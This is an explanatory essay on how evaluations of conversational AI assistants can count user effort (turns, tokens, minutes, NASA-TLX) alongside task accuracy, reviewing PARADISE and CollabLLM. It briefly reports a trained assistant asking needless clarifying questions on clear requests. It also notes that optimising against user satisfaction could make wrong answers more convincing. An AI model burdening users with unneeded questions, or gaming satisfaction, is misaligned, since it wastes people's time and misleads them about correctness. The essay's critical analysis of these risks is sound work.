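# Measuring User Effort Alongside Task Accuracy in Evaluations of Interactive AI Assistants

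## What an interaction costs the user and how it is counted

A person using a conversational AI assistant has to read, write, correct, wait and check. Together, these demands are the interaction cost. Most evaluations leave it out and record only a task score, which measures the final result, such as the share of maths problems solved or the share of automatic checks that a piece of code passes.

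Suppose a user wants a spreadsheet formula for overtime pay. Assistant A first gives a long explanation of several overtime rules and asks which one the employer applies. The user replies, and A's second message contains the right formula. Assistant B starts with a formula based on the wrong rule. The user points this out, gets a formula with a different fault, and reaches the right one only after writing six messages. Both conversations end in the same correct formula, so both get full marks for accuracy. The difference in user effort can be very large. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) reports two travel-planning sessions with the same quality rating, one of which took about 70 times as much interaction as the other.

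A turn here is one message from either side. The user took two turns with A and six with B. Studies count turns differently. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to collaborate over several exchanges, counts a user's message and the reply to it as one turn. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, roughly three quarters of an English word.

The user's opening message was underspecified because it left out the overtime rule that the assistant needed. A asked a clarifying question. B guessed, and the user then had to send repairs, which are messages correcting a misunderstanding. People often do not spell out what they want, as Wu and colleagues point out, and sometimes begin with only a rough idea of it.

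Hiring people to hold thousands of such conversations is expensive, so many evaluations use a simulated user, which is a language model told to play the user and given a goal that the assistant cannot see. Its turns and tokens can be counted just as a person's can, but it does not get tired or bored, and its response time depends on the hardware. This limits what an evaluation without people can measure.

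### Where the cost comes from

The theory behind these measures comes from psychology and predates language models. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of students on either side of a screen, each student with the same twelve abstract shapes. One student, the director, had the shapes in a target order and told the other how to arrange a matching row. Eight pairs did this six times each, with a new order every time. Directors averaged 41 words and 3.7 turns per shape on the first trial, and 8 words and about one turn on the sixth. One director first described a shape as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and later called it "the ice skater". The error rate over the whole experiment was 2%, so placement accuracy had almost no room to improve, even though the number of words directors used fell by four fifths.

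Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the pattern by a principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that speaker and listener try to minimise their combined work from the moment the speaker starts to refer to something until both accept that the listener has understood. The principle explains why people knowingly open with an inadequate description, which can look careless if one considers the speaker alone. They are short of time or do not know what the listener will need, and they rely on the listener to ask. A user who sends an assistant a vague first message may be doing the same, since answering one good question can take less effort than anticipating every detail.

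Not everyone accepts that speakers minimize their joint effort. Davies (2006) turned several rival principles into hypotheses, coded the effort in each utterance of a body of dialogue, and found the strongest support for the principle that speakers minimize their *individual* effort instead. This dispute matters less for assistants than for people, because only the user's effort is worth sparing. An evaluation needs to measure how much of the joint work the user does.

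*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) itemises that work as eleven costs of grounding, which means reaching a shared belief that both sides have understood a message well enough for the purpose at hand. The speaker bears the costs of formulating an utterance and producing it, by voice or keyboard. The addressee bears the costs of receiving it, which includes waiting while the other party finishes, and understanding it. Both bear the remaining seven: starting up, delays, loss of precise timing, changes of speaker, showing things, making mistakes and repairing them.

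Imai and colleagues reduce Clark and Brennan's list of costs to formulation, reception and repair. They measure formulation by the user's tokens and reception by the assistant's, and they don't count repair separately, reasoning that every repair already adds tokens to the conversation. This is convenient, but it leaves out the cost of understanding, since a dense paragraph counts the same as a plain one of equal length. Clark and Brennan also stress that the costs trade off against each other. Very terse replies may save the user some reading but cause more repairs.

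### Five units and what they leave out

User turns are the easiest thing to count. Each one requires the user to return to the conversation, see where it stands and respond, and in Clark and Brennan's account every extra turn adds to the effort. But a turn can be anything from the word "yes" to a page of instructions, and an assistant can lower the count by putting ten questions in one message.

The number of tokens the user writes comes closer to measuring the effort of writing. It overstates that effort when the user pastes text, since pasting a contract of several thousand tokens takes two keystrokes. It also leaves out the work of thinking and finding information. Answering A's question took a few words, but the user might have had to find an employment contract first.

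Visible assistant tokens, meaning those shown to the user, serve as a proxy for reading. They are better treated as a measure of how much text the user was shown than of how much they read, because people skim long answers, jump to the formula at the end, and reread difficult sentences.

Elapsed time combines reading, typing, thinking and waiting in one measure that needs no explanation. It also includes interruptions, such as phone calls, and varies with the user's typing speed and the load on the provider's servers. The time a simulated user takes doesn't indicate how long a person would take.

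Rated workload comes from asking people afterwards. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales, each running from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. In the full procedure the person also goes through all fifteen possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5, and the overall score is

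workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15.

Many studies skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings. With or without the comparisons, this is the only one of the five units that measures strain directly, but its overall score mixes effort with outcome. On the performance scale, people rate how well they think the task went, with failure at the high end. Someone who distrusts the final formula will therefore report a heavier workload, however short the conversation was. Reporting the six scales separately keeps that judgment apart from the other ratings.

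None of these units measures what the provider spends on computing, which grows with all the tokens a model processes, including those nobody reads. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the interface hides some or all of it. A system may also draft several replies and show only one. In the conversation itself, hidden tokens affect the user only by adding waiting time. Provider spending and user effort can move in opposite directions. If B had used five thousand hidden tokens to work out which overtime rule was likely to apply, the provider's bill would have risen, but the user might have had four or five fewer corrections to make. A token total from the provider's records is therefore a poor measure of user effort unless it excludes hidden tokens.

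### From tokens to minutes

Converting visible tokens into minutes requires a reading rate and a typing rate. Brysbaert (2019, *How many words do we read per minute?*) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, well below the often-quoted 300. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and people reading English as a second language are slower.

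Typing speed is harder to estimate. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 169,000 volunteers averaged 51.56 words a minute, with a standard deviation of 20.2. People writing to an assistant are probably slower. The volunteers came from a typing-test website, were mostly young, and copied sentences they had just read. Timing ran from the first keypress to the last, so it excluded thinking beforehand, and a "word" meant any five characters, slightly shorter than an ordinary English word with its space.

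Composing is slower than copying, but estimates of the gap vary. In a 1999 experiment by Karat and colleagues, cited in Bailey's summary of typical human speeds, participants managed 33 words a minute when copying and 19 when composing. Vertanen and Kristensson (2014), in *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task*, had crowdworkers invent short messages and found only modest reductions in speed. Explaining what is wrong with a formula probably takes more thought than texting a friend, so it seems safest to do the calculation at both 51.56 and 19 words a minute.

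Suppose, then, that the user typed 60 words to A and 150 to B, and that A's replies came to 900 words and B's to 300. Leaving waiting aside,

minutes = words read ÷ 238 + words typed ÷ typing rate.

At the copying rate, A takes 3.78 minutes of reading and 1.16 minutes of typing, while B takes 1.26 minutes of reading and 2.91 minutes of typing. The table lists the totals alongside the other counts.

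| Unit | Assistant A | Assistant B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 2 | 6 | A |
| User tokens | 80 | 200 | A |
| Visible assistant tokens | 1,200 | 400 | B |
| All visible tokens | 1,280 | 600 | B |
| Minutes, typing at 51.56 words a minute | 4.9 | 4.2 | B |
| Minutes, typing at 19 words a minute | 6.9 | 9.2 | A |

Conversation A is shorter than B when counted in turns but longer when counted in tokens. Which one takes less time depends on how fast the user types. A's extra 600 words take about two and a half minutes to read, and B's extra 90 words take just as long to type at roughly 36 words a minute, so B takes less time only for users who type faster than that. *Young People on Cellphones Are Catching Up to Their Parents' Keyboard Typing Speeds*, in *Discover*, reports that people typing with both thumbs on a phone average about 38 words a minute, a speed at which the two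 conversations take about the same time.

Waiting time can overturn the result again. B's user waits for six replies and A's for two, so a delay of twelve seconds per reply is enough to eliminate the lead B has at the faster typing rate. A model that reasons at length before each answer can easily take that long.

The same rates can be used to check formulas that add user and assistant tokens together. Reading a word takes about a fifth as long as copying one, and about a twelfth as long as composing one at 19 words a minute. Imai and colleagues count an assistant token as half a user token, which gives reading much more weight than it would get from time alone. The extra weight may be justified, since reading a reply to an actual problem includes judging whether it is right, which Brysbaert's figure does not cover.

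### Setting cost beside accuracy

However an evaluation measures user effort, it has to relate that effort to the task score. The simplest way is to report both, as Wu and colleagues do by listing accuracy and token counts in adjacent columns. This is enough if one assistant is more accurate and also requires less effort, but if the more accurate assistant requires more effort, readers have to decide for themselves whether the added accuracy is worth it.

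Another way to combine effort and accuracy is to multiply effort by a weight and subtract the result from the task score. This gives each assistant a single number, so they can always be ranked. PARADISE, a 1997 framework for spoken dialogue systems, did this, and Wu and colleagues subtract a token penalty during training. The weight sets how much accuracy a minute or a thousand tokens of the user's attention is worth. Someone has to choose it or estimate it from data, and a different weight can reverse the ranking of two assistants.

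The third option is to plot accuracy against user effort, which avoids having to choose a weight for each. An assistant is then clearly worse only if another is at least as accurate for less effort, or more accurate for the same effort. A plot can also track the task score after each exchange in a single conversation, to show when further effort from the user stops improving the result.

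## PARADISE: weighting dialogue costs by user satisfaction

Subtracting effort from accuracy requires a weight that relates the two, which researchers working on spoken dialogue systems lacked in the 1990s. In 1995 Danieli and Gerbino compared two telephone agents that gave out Italian train times. Agent A checked what it had heard with a yes-or-no question before moving on. Agent B included its guess in the next question, so callers had to object if the guess was wrong. Agent A completed more transactions and needed fewer repairs, but its conversations were about twice as long. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) pointed out in *PARADISE* that these results did not show whether A's higher success or B's brevity mattered more.

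In PARADISE (PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation), people talk to the agents and then rate their satisfaction. A regression finds the weights for success and for each cost that best predict those ratings.

### Success and cost on one scale

The evaluator first draws up what Walker and colleagues call an attribute-value matrix, a list of the information the caller and agent must exchange. For a simplified timetable, it has four attributes: departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. The caller supplies the cities and the part of the day, and the agent supplies the time. Each test scenario has a key of correct values, such as Torino, Milano, evening, 8 pm. After the call, the evaluator compares the values the two sides ended up with against the key. A misunderstanding corrected during the call affects only the dialogue costs, not the success score.

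Some values will match by luck, since anyone guessing between morning and evening is right about half the time. PARADISE therefore measures success by kappa, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) ÷ (1 − P(E)).

P(A) is the share of values that match the key, and P(E) is the share expected to match by chance. To estimate P(E), the evaluator squares each value's share of all the entries in the keys and adds up the squares. Kappa is 1 when everything matches and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for 100 conversations per agent, in which agent A gets 79.5% of the values right and agent B gets 59%. P(E) is 0.079 for both, so kappa is 0.777 for agent A and 0.555 for agent B.

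That P(E) looks too low because it pools all fourteen possible values, even though "Milano", for example, can't be a time of day. According to a footnote in the paper, pooling inflates kappa. Calculating chance agreement within each attribute and averaging the results raises P(E) to about 0.32 and lowers the kappas to roughly 0.70 and 0.40. A still scores higher, but the change is large enough to matter when comparing agents on different tasks, which is the main reason for using kappa.

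Costs are the things an evaluator wants less of in a dialogue. The 1997 paper counts all utterances by both sides, and separately counts those spent on repair. In its two sample calls, the caller finds the same 8 pm train, but the call with agent A takes 23 utterances, ten of them repairs, while the call with agent B takes ten utterances and half a repair. PARADISE splits an utterance's cost between the attributes it serves, and the caller's one correction to agent B counts as half a repair because it also supplies the part of the day.

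Kappa never exceeds 1, while a call can contain dozens of repairs. To make the weights comparable, PARADISE converts each measure to a z-score, N(x), by subtracting the sample mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A call of 23 utterances, in a sample with a mean of 38.6 and a standard deviation of 18.9, has a z-score of −0.83. The full formula is then

performance = α × N(kappa) − sum of (wᵢ × N(cᵢ)),

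where α is the weight on success, each cᵢ is a cost and wᵢ is its weight. Multiple linear regression supplies the weights, with satisfaction as the quantity to predict. Once the weights are known, evaluators can score further conversations without collecting any more ratings.

### A worked example with invented users

The paper demonstrates the fitting on 16 hypothetical users, eight for each agent, who rate their satisfaction from 1 to 6.

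| Mean per conversation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27.0 | 10.1 |
| Performance | −0.44 | 0.44 |

A regression on kappa, utterances and repairs finds that only kappa and repairs are significant. A second regression on those two gives

performance = 0.40 × N(kappa) − 0.78 × N(repairs),

which accounts for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. A's mean kappa is 0.24 standard deviations above the average for all 16 users, and its mean number of repairs is 0.69 above. Its performance is therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44. B's score is the mirror image because the two groups are the same size and the z-scores average to zero. For A to come out ahead, success would have to weigh nearly three times as much as repairs, whereas the regression gave it about half as much. Even so,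 the difference between the agents reaches only p < 0.07, which Walker and colleagues call a trend.

The number of utterances drops out of the regression, although B's calls are little more than half as long as A's. Utterances and repairs correlate at 0.91 in this sample, so length adds almost no information once repairs are included. Users may still care about length, because the weight of 0.78 covers both repairs and the extra talk that came with them, and the data cannot separate the two.

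The distinction matters for the agents in the original dispute. In Danieli and Gerbino's results, A had much longer calls than B but fewer repairs, whereas the invented data assume the opposite about repairs. The fitted formula would credit an agent like that for its success and lack of repairs, and ignore the length of its calls. So the example shows how to settle such a dispute, but not which of the original agents was better.

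### What real callers cared about

Walker, Litman and colleagues followed up in 1998 with two working systems in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*. ELVIS read people their email over the telephone, and TOOT looked up Amtrak train times. After each call, users filled in a survey, and the sum of their answers became the satisfaction score.

Neither formula includes kappa. Whether users *thought* they had completed the task predicted their satisfaction better than whether they actually had. For ELVIS, the other significant factors were elapsed time and speech recognition accuracy, which had the largest weight of the three. For TOOT, they were recognition accuracy and how often the caller interrupted the system. No efficiency measure was significant for TOOT.

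Walker and colleagues suggest that people judge elapsed time poorly and are much more aware of confusion and requests to repeat themselves. If so, weights fitted to satisfaction will undervalue time that users lose without noticing. Someone who cares about an employee's working day would still want to count those minutes.

The TOOT experiment also shows that perceived success can differ from actual success. In *Evaluating Response Strategies in a Web-Based Spoken Dialogue Agent*, Litman, Pan and Walker had 12 researchers make four calls each. Half of the calls went to a "literal" version that listed matching trains three at a time, and half to a "cooperative" version that summarised the options and offered to narrow them down. On one task, the literal version happened to list the right train immediately. Its users got everything right, while users of the cooperative version scored 65%. On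 another task, where no train matched the request, all users of the cooperative version believed they had succeeded, compared with half of those using the literal one. Everyone who succeeded knew it, but some who failed believed they had succeeded. The two versions did not differ in turns or elapsed time on any task, so measuring efficiency alone would have shown no difference between them.

### Adding success and cost

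Under the additive formula, a repair lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the conversation succeeds. Walker and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable in 1997, but acknowledged that later data might require interaction terms, which let the weight of one factor depend on the level of another.

Their own example suggests why it might. In that sample, a kappa of 0.19 means that one value out of four was right. With the fitted weights, a call with that result and no repairs scores 0.54, while a call that gets all four values right after an average number of repairs scores 0.29. The 0.54 is an extrapolation, because every failed call among the 16 invented users took at least 18 repairs. But a present-day assistant can easily produce a quick, fluent failure by giving one confident wrong answer that the user doesn't question.

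Kappa makes this worse by treating all failures alike. The 1998 paper acknowledges that kappa does not distinguish a wrong answer from no answer, although a caller who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere. Kappa also gives no extra credit for a better answer, such as an express train instead of a slow one, even if finding it took a longer conversation. Despite these problems, the additive form is still in use, including in the reward with which Wu and colleagues trained their model in 2025.

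### Moving the weights to another task

Evaluators could fit the weights once and run no further surveys if the weights held everywhere. Walker and colleagues warned in 1997 against assuming that they do, and the evidence since then is mixed. Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) trained models on part of a collection of dialogues, tested them on the rest, and found that the models carried over well between two systems.

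*The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) reports a very different result, based on two experiments with a single weather-information service. In both, a hidden human did the speech understanding so that recognition errors would not mask other effects. The human also chose the system's replies in the first experiment, which had 76 users. In the second, which had 68, software chose them.

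Satisfaction in the first experiment depended mainly on how often the system said it had no data, with a weight of −0.69. In the second, it depended on how often the system checked earlier information, on elapsed time and on kappa. The two formulas have no predictor in common. They explained 58% and 26% of the variance after Hajdinjak and Mihelič removed about a tenth of the observations as outliers, but 44% and 18% with those observations included.

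Part of the instability comes from the method. A z-score measures distance in units of the sample's spread, so a factor that hardly varies cannot predict much, even if people care about it a lot. In the weather experiments, mean kappa was 0.94 and 0.98. Nearly everyone got the right forecast, so success could not explain why some users were happier than others. A small weight on success may therefore mean only that all the systems compared were good at the task, and it would be a mistake to apply that weight to a harder task where they often fail.

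PARADISE can also score part of a dialogue, such as the exchanges that correct the departure city, using the weights fitted to whole dialogues. In the invented data, A's method of correcting the city scores −0.28 and B's scores 0.45. This assumes that users weigh the parts as they weigh the whole, which Walker and colleagues said needed testing. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) makes the related objection that a rating of a whole conversation cannot identify the turn that pleased or annoyed the user. One remedy is to have users rate the dialogue after every turn, as in a 2009 experiment described in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), where they pressed a key from 1 to 5. This shows where the trouble occurred, but it also adds to the user effort being studied.

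### Satisfaction as the standard

PARADISE depends on a user satisfaction score, and the survey that produces it is open to criticism. Its questions range from whether the synthetic voice was easy to understand to whether the person would use the system regularly. Hone and Graham objected in 2000 that adding up the answers makes sense only if all the questions measure the same thing, which nobody had shown. Hajdinjak and Mihelič found that the set of significant predictors changed depending on which answers were added up, or which single question was used, to measure satisfaction. They recommend adding up only the answers to questions about the part of the system being evaluated.

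*PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus* (Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues, 2011) raises a more basic doubt about whether task success and dialogue costs reliably predict satisfaction. The study analysed 76 telephone calls in which patrons requested books from a New York library for readers of braille and recorded books. It counted a request as successful if the librarian identified a specific title. The share of successful requests was among the best predictors of satisfaction in the 50 calls used to build the model, but it was not significant in the 26 calls held back for testing. Costs were even less reliable predictors. The significant predictors in the test calls included how many requests were open-ended and how often the two people talked over each other outside the book requests, which Passonneau and colleagues interpret as a sign of rapport.

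Dialogue 4 had the lowest success rate, at 62.5%, but the highest satisfaction score in the collection, at 4.7 out of 5. The patron made many requests, some for particular books and some for anything by a given author. Working out together what somebody would like to read takes extra turns, and the patron may have enjoyed those turns. If so, a formula that counts every turn as a cost would leave out that benefit.

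However, two annotators, not the callers, filled in the satisfaction survey. They listened to the recordings and answered as they thought each caller would have, and their scores all fell between 3.8 and 4.7. More than 90% of requests succeeded, so success had little room to vary. The final model used 15 predictors and explained 79% of the variance in the 26 test calls, but 15 columns of random numbers would explain about 60% on average in a sample that small. The study is stronger evidence that other factors affect satisfaction than it is that success and cost don't matter.

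Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues applied PARADISE to a current coding assistant in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment* (2026). They had 49 programmers use the command-line version of GitHub Copilot to judge whether a medical-records system's code met requirements drawn from HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data. For each requirement, the assistant had to assess how far the code satisfied it, explain why, and identify the relevant lines. Two experts had worked out reference answers.

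The programmers were satisfied with the assistant's answers, giving its verdicts an average of 3.27, its reasoning 3.31 and its code locations 3.34 on a four-point scale of agreement. But measured against the experts' answers, the verdicts scored 0.381 and the code locations 0.203 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. For example, when a requirement called for procedures for creating passwords, the assistant cited a file that resets them, and the participant strongly agreed with the citation.

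For the satisfaction model, Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues started with 21 possible predictors in 32 dialogues and removed the least useful one at a time until all those left were significant. Three survived:

satisfaction = −0.583 × N(words per response) − 0.485 × N(information-giving turns) + 0.422 × N(proactive turns).

Task success was the last predictor removed from the model, at p = 0.134. According to the presentation of the study, whether the system was right did not predict satisfaction. This fairly describes the fitted model, but 32 dialogues are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The success variable also reached 1.80, and kappa cannot exceed 1, so the study did not test PARADISE's usual measure of task success.

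The general pattern of the cost weights is easier to believe than the individual weights. People were less satisfied with long responses, which fits the idea that reading is a burden. The presentation interprets the weight on information-giving turns as a reason not to overload users with information. But the number of these turns correlated at 0.981 with the total number of turns, which had been dropped because of that correlation. The data therefore can't show whether people disliked being given information or just disliked long conversations, the same ambiguity as with repairs and utterances in 1997. Of the 36 proactive turns in the whole collection, 12 came from one dialogue. Elapsed time was not kept in the model either, perhaps because sessions, the longest of which lasted more than 15 hours, included time when users weren't working with Copilot.

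Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues warn developers not to optimise an assistant against their formula, because this would probably make its wrong answers more convincing. Walker and colleagues had proposed doing this with PARADISE in 1998, using its score as a reward for the agent, and they showed on ELVIS how the agent could learn which dialogue strategy to prefer. The risk was smaller with email and train times, because a user who writes down the wrong departure time will soon find out, whereas a programmer who cannot tell whether a file satisfies a privacy law may never discover the mistake.

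Satisfaction ratings are still useful for weighing one dialogue cost against another, such as a long answer against an extra question, because users experience both. But when users cannot check the answer, their ratings are a poor guide to how much weight correctness should get. It then makes more sense to measure accuracy against an independent standard and weight it by how serious a mistake would be.

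## CollabLLM: counting the tokens a user has to read

PARADISE bases its weights on users' satisfaction with a system. CollabLLM, which Wu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, also combines success and user effort into one score, but Wu and colleagues chose the weight on effort themselves. They used the score to train a language model, then tested the model with simulated users and with people, so the tokens saved can be compared with the minutes saved.

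Training from human feedback usually rewards one reply at a time. This gives a model little reward for asking a clarifying question, because any benefit comes later in the conversation. Wu and colleagues instead score a reply by how the conversation is likely to continue after it. The model drafts several replies. A simulated user responds to each draft, and the two carry on for up to two more exchanges. Wu and colleagues run three such continuations per draft and average their scores. Training then makes the drafts with higher averages more likely.

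In one CollabLLM example, the user wants a Python function that splits a text file into words using NLTK, a language-processing library. One reply gives code straight away, but also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never asked for. The other asks which version of NLTK the user has, which splitting method to use and whether to handle errors. A judge model that rates only the reply's helpfulness gives the immediate code a higher score. The task score is zero for both, since the code is wrong and the questions contain no final solution. But when the simulation runs two or three exchanges ahead, the questions score much higher, because the user's answers lead to code that passes every test.

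### The reward and the price of a token

For a conversation t and a user's goal g, Wu and colleagues define the reward as

R(t, g) = S(Extract(t), y) − min[λ × TokenCount(t), 1] + J(t).

Extract(t) is the final solution in the conversation, and S compares it with y, the reference solution for the goal. The middle term is a penalty on the tokens the user reads and writes, capped at 1. J(t) is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how interactive the assistant was. The judge is instructed to give the top rating only to assistants that are very engaging and ask all the relevant questions.

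The paper's appendix lists λ, the penalty per token, as 0.0001 for writing documents and 0.0005 for coding and maths. A thousand tokens therefore carry a penalty of 0.1 in a document task and 0.5 in a maths task, where a correct answer is worth 1. Reading a thousand tokens takes a little over three minutes, and few people who need the answer to a maths problem would give up half their chance of getting it to save that time.

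Wu and colleagues explain the lower λ for documents by the penalty's upper limit, which long documents would easily reach with a larger λ. They didn't derive λ from the value of users' time. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a public guide to training CollabLLM that Shirley Wu helped prepare, uses 0.0001 for maths too. At that value, a thousand tokens count as much as ten percentage points of accuracy instead of fifty.

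The penalty stops rising when it reaches 1, at 10,000 tokens for documents and 2,000 for coding and maths. In the maths test, the assistant's side of the conversation alone averaged 3,400 tokens before training and 2,370 after it, and conversations of these two lengths receive the same penalty. The penalty could still have influenced training, because it applies to the conversation so far plus at most two more exchanges, which is often much shorter than a finished conversation.

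### Three tasks and a simulated user

For the document task, Wu and colleagues took 100 articles from the blogging site Medium and summarised each one into a writing request. They scored the assistant's document with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the document shares with the original article, so a good article in different words would score badly.

The coding task uses 600 problems from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python exercises, and is scored by the pass rate on automatic tests. The maths task uses 200 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and a judge model checks each final answer against the correct one.

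GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user in all three. It has the full problem but is instructed to begin with vague or incomplete requests, as a person saving effort might. It is also instructed to make occasional mistakes, such as misspelling a word, and to mention personal preferences. It ends the chat when its request has been met or the assistant seems unable to help further.

Wu and colleagues compare their trained models with two baselines. Base is Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, without further training. Proactive Base is the same model with a long prompt containing instructions to ask clarifying questions, consider how much the user has to read and type, and offer multiple-choice options. The main comparisons use the trained version called Online DPO. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of replies in which one is better than the other.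 "Online" means that the model takes part in the simulations during training.

| Task | Assistant | Task score (%) | Assistant tokens | Interactivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Base | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46.0 |
| | Proactive Base | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62.0 |
| | Online DPO | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92.0 |
| Coding | Base | 9.3 | 1,590 | 22.0 |
| | Proactive Base | 11.0 | 1,510 | 33.7 |
| | Online DPO | 13.0 | 1,310 | 52.0 |
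| Maths | Base | 11.0 | 3,400 | 44.0 |
| | Proactive Base | 12.5 | 2,900 | 46.0 |
| | Online DPO | 16.5 | 2,370 | 60.0 |

Online DPO has the highest task score and the fewest tokens of the three assistants on every task, so it ranks first on these measures regardless of how much weight tokens get. Wu and colleagues report an 18.5% improvement in task performance, the average of three relative gains over Proactive Base. In percentage points, the gains are modest, at 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0. Assuming one conversation per problem, the maths gain is 33 correct answers out of 200 instead of 25, a difference so small that it could be due to chance.

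The scores are also low by later standards. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports 69% for an untrained model of similar size on MATH problems of the same difficulty level, although its simulated user states the problem in full.

The token counts are harder to interpret because at least 83% of the maths conversations ended without a correct answer, so the averages mostly reflect the length of failed conversations. A conversation can be short because the assistant solved the problem quickly or because the simulated user gave up early, and an average over all conversations treats both the same way. Dividing total tokens by the number of correct answers avoids rewarding quick failures. Base produced about 31,000 tokens per correct maths answer, Proactive Base 23,000 and Online DPO 14,000.

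### Tokens the metric leaves out

The reward penalizes both what the user reads and what the user writes, but the token counts in the results include only what the assistant generates. An assistant can therefore improve its reported efficiency by making the user write more.

In the NLTK example, the simulated user answers the assistant's questions in about 50 words. At the rates used earlier, typing 50 words takes as long as reading 230 if the user is copying text, and more than 600 if the user is composing it. If a question replaces 200 words of explanation and takes 50 words to answer, the reported token count falls but the user spends longer. The question about the library version was especially inefficient, since the user did not know the answer. Zeng and colleagues later addressed this gap by counting the user's replies separately.

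The interactivity rating makes the problem worse, because it rewards questions directly. Putting the averages from the table into the reward formula gives a rough estimate of each term's contribution. In the document task, Online DPO scores 0.046 more than Base for similarity to the article, 0.049 more for using fewer tokens and 0.46 more for interactivity. The interactivity gain would offset the penalty for 4,600 extra tokens. In maths, accuracy adds 0.055, interactivity adds 0.16 and the token penalty adds nothing, because both averages are over the limit. These estimates leave out the user's own tokens and treat the averages as single conversations, but the interactivity term is so much larger than the others that a more exact calculation would probably lead to the same conclusion.

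A further test suggests that a model trained this way asks too many questions. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on coding and gave it questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for Base. But it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, against 10% for Base, and each time the user would have had to write a reply that the assistant didn't need.

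### How long people took

The study with people used only the writing task. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and gave each of them Base, Proactive Base or CollabLLM without saying which. Participants chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, made notes on it, and then wrote the document with the assistant over at least eight exchanges. They rated the interaction every three exchanges, and at the end rated both the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10.

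CollabLLM's documents received an average quality rating of 8.50, which is 0.12 above the better baseline according to Wu and colleagues' summary for Microsoft. The paper's abstract reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This appears to be the percentage-point gap between the 56.9% of CollabLLM users who rated their document "very good" and the 39.3% of Base users who did. Participants rated their own documents, so there is no independent task score to compare with the times. This matters less for a personal essay than for code or a legal question, because the writer can reasonably judge whether the text says what they meant.

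People using CollabLLM took 10.4% less time than those using Base and 15.6% less than those using Proactive Base. So people spent about 6% longer with Proactive Base than with Base (0.896 ÷ 0.844 ≈ 1.06), even though Proactive Base had produced 12% fewer tokens in the simulated document task.

| Base = 100 | Base | Proactive Base | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant tokens, simulated users | 100 | 88 | 80 |
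| Time spent, real users | 100 | 106 | 90 |

CollabLLM ranks first on both measures, but the baselines rank differently on each. A developer who had only the token counts would conclude that prompting a model to ask questions reduces user effort, but the times suggest that prompting increases it.

### Why fewer tokens might take longer

Wu and colleagues attribute the longer times to unnecessary questions. One participant complained that Proactive Base "asked me the same questions over and over". The size of the gap fits this explanation. The Microsoft summary says that CollabLLM saved 129 seconds compared with the best baseline. If that baseline is Base, the faster of the two, then people took about 20.7 minutes with Base, 18.5 with CollabLLM and 22 with Proactive Base. (The paper's average of 28.4 minutes per conversation is higher, presumably because it includes breaks.)

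In the simulation, Proactive Base produced 310 fewer tokens than Base, which should save about a minute of reading. But people took about 76 seconds longer with Proactive Base, which leaves roughly two and a quarter minutes to explain. Typing a few extra answers would account for that time, since at 19 words a minute it is enough for 43 words, or about five more in each of eight messages.

Reading all 2,490 of Base's tokens would take just under eight minutes, less than two fifths of the time people spent with it, so a change in assistant tokens has a limited effect on total time. Even if token counts measured reading perfectly, a 12% cut in tokens would shorten the session by only about 5%, and a little extra typing or thinking can cancel that out.

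The token counts and the times come from different conversations, so another possibility is that the simulated users behaved differently from the real ones. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a commentary on CollabLLM, reports that CollabLLM's developers found that real users wrote shorter, more fragmented sentences than the simulated user and often changed the direction of the conversation. Proactive Base may have produced more text for people than for GPT-4o-mini, in which case the problem is the simulation and not the use of tokens as a measure. Comparing the times with token counts from the same human conversations would help settle the question.

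There is other evidence against relying on simulated users of this kind. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) found that training an assistant against a role-playing model gave it no measurable advantage with real people.

The 6% gap could also be noise. With three groups of equal size, each assistant would have had about 67 users, and writing times vary widely from person to person. If the standard deviation were half the average time, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be nearly 9%. The gap between the baselines would then be well within the range of chance, and CollabLLM's 10.4% advantage over Base might be too. The study therefore doesn't establish that Proactive Base slows people down, but it does show that a 12% reduction in simulated tokens did not bring a noticeable saving in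 time.

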